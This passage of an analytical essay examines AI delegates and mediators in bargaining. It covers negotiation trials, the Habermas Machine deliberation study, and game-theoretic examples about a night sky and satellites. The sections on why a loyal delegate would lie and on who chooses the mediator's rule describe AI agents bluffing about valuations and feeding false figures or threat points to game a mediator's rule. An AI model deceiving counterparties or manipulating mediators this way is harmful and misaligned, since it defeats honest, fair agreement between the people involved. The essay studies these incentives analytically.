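The tenancy and job negotiations are the closest to moral trade, but the researchers decided in advance how many points each issue was worth. No agent represented someone who thought an issue was sacred. Anthropic's participants were colleagues with $100 each, and the company hadn't made their market especially competitive. We can learn little from these conditions about groups that distrust each other, can threaten each other, or might break an agreement later.

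The trials are therefore better evidence that delegates can reduce the effort needed for simple deals than that they can settle society-wide disputes. The problems seen in the trials may carry over more easily to those disputes. An agent that overlooks good offers from restaurants will probably do no better in a dispute over the climate, though a more capable agent might manage both.

### Why a loyal delegate would lie

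A capable and loyal delegate would still have reason to misstate its owner's valuation. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes negotiations between a seller's agent, which researchers trained by rewarding good results, and several buyers' agents with hidden budgets. In one negotiation over a baby product listed at $34.99, a buyer's agent that could spend $38.37 first offered $10.45 to leave itself room to bargain.

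The night-sky case shows the harm this behaviour does. Suppose the delegates' valuations are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and they play Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, in which each names a price and B pays the average of the two if B's price is higher.

Suppose A's delegate honestly names A's valuation. If B's delegate offers x, a deal happens with probability x/100. A's price in those deals is x/2 on average, so B pays 3x/4 on average. If B values the sky at v, its expected gain is

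(x/100) × (v − 3x/4),

which is largest when x is two thirds of v. A loyal delegate therefore offers 67 when the sky is worth 100 to B. The table gives each side's average gain, counting cases without a deal as zero.

| How the delegates behave | A's average gain | B's average gain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| A's is honest and B's makes its best response | 3.7 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
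| Both bargain as well as they can | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.1 |

Two owners, A and B, would both do better on average if their AI delegates were honest. But if only A's delegate is honest, B gains at A's expense, so A will want a delegate that bluffs too. The loss from bluffing is modest with two parties, but it can be far larger when a deal needs the consent of everyone in a large group.

Making the delegates themselves incapable of lying wouldn't be enough, because an owner could give an honest delegate a false figure.

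### A mediator that looks for common ground

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler of Google DeepMind and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups in Britain gave the system their opinions on subjects such as Brexit, immigration and childcare, and it drafted statements of what each group had in common. Participants criticised the drafts, and the system revised them.

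Across the research, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators by a fairly small margin. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that they did so in 56 per cent of cases, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people only shared their opinions. The results held in a citizens' assembly that reflected the country's population.

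It is less clear whether minorities benefited. According to the study's abstract, quoted in the blog post *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), the system gave dissenting voices a prominent place. According to the Harvard summary, the AI's statements presented the majority's position better than the human mediators' statements did, but there was no significant difference in how well they included the minority's. Both can be true if the human mediators also paid attention to dissent.

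*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in deliberation. This could help a compromise last, because people may be more willing to honour terms they worked out together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that researchers have demonstrated many uses of language models in deliberation but have done relatively little to measure how well they work.

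Endorsing a statement is also much easier than making a concession. A and B might both agree that the night sky is precious and that satellites are useful, but still disagree about how many satellites to launch.

Tessler said his team trained the Habermas machine to find overlap between people's ideas, not to persuade them (*Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"*, 2024). But the best moral trades may lie outside that overlap. If environmentalists take the Earth and utilitarians take the distant galaxies, both get nearly everything they want even though they agree about very little. A mediator that summarised their shared views could miss this deal, so one meant to help them trade would also have to look for their differences.

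### Who chooses the mediator's rule

Suppose a mediator knows exactly what three groups want and finds three efficient plans for the sky. The groups can't make side payments. The table gives each group's gain compared with no agreement.

| Plan | A | B | C | Total gain | Product of gains | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches all year | 14 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 56 | 2 |
| Launches in summer only | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 144 | 3 |
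| A few shared satellites | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

A mediator that maximises the total gain would propose launches all year. One that follows Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the groups' gains, would propose launches in summer only. One that maximises the smallest gain would propose a few shared satellites. Each rule selects a different group's favourite plan, so all three groups have reason to argue about the rule before mediation starts.

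The rules are also open to different kinds of lie, and a capable delegate would soon discover which lie works on which mediator. If C multiplies all its figures by 10, the totals become 36, 44 and 48, and the mediator that maximises the total now proposes C's favourite plan, the shared satellites. This lie doesn't affect Nash's rule, because all three products grow tenfold. But if C claimed that its threat point was 2.8 better than it really is, its apparent gains would be −0.8, 0.2 and 1.2. It would seem certain to reject the first plan, and the products for the other two would be 9.6 and 19.2, so Nash's rule would also select the satellites.

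If the groups voted on the plans with one vote each, summer-only launches would beat either alternative two to one. But if votes were weighted by resources and A owned more than half of them, A could choose year-round launches. The groups would therefore first have to agree on how to count votes. Krier's answer to such questions is democratic politics, which already assumes that everyone counts equally.

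A mediator might still help, since people may accept terms from a neutral party that they would reject from a rival. But as long as every group can refuse, the mediator can only make suggestions. If A holds out for launches all year and C holds out for a few shared satellites, there is no agreement, and none of the three groups gains anything.
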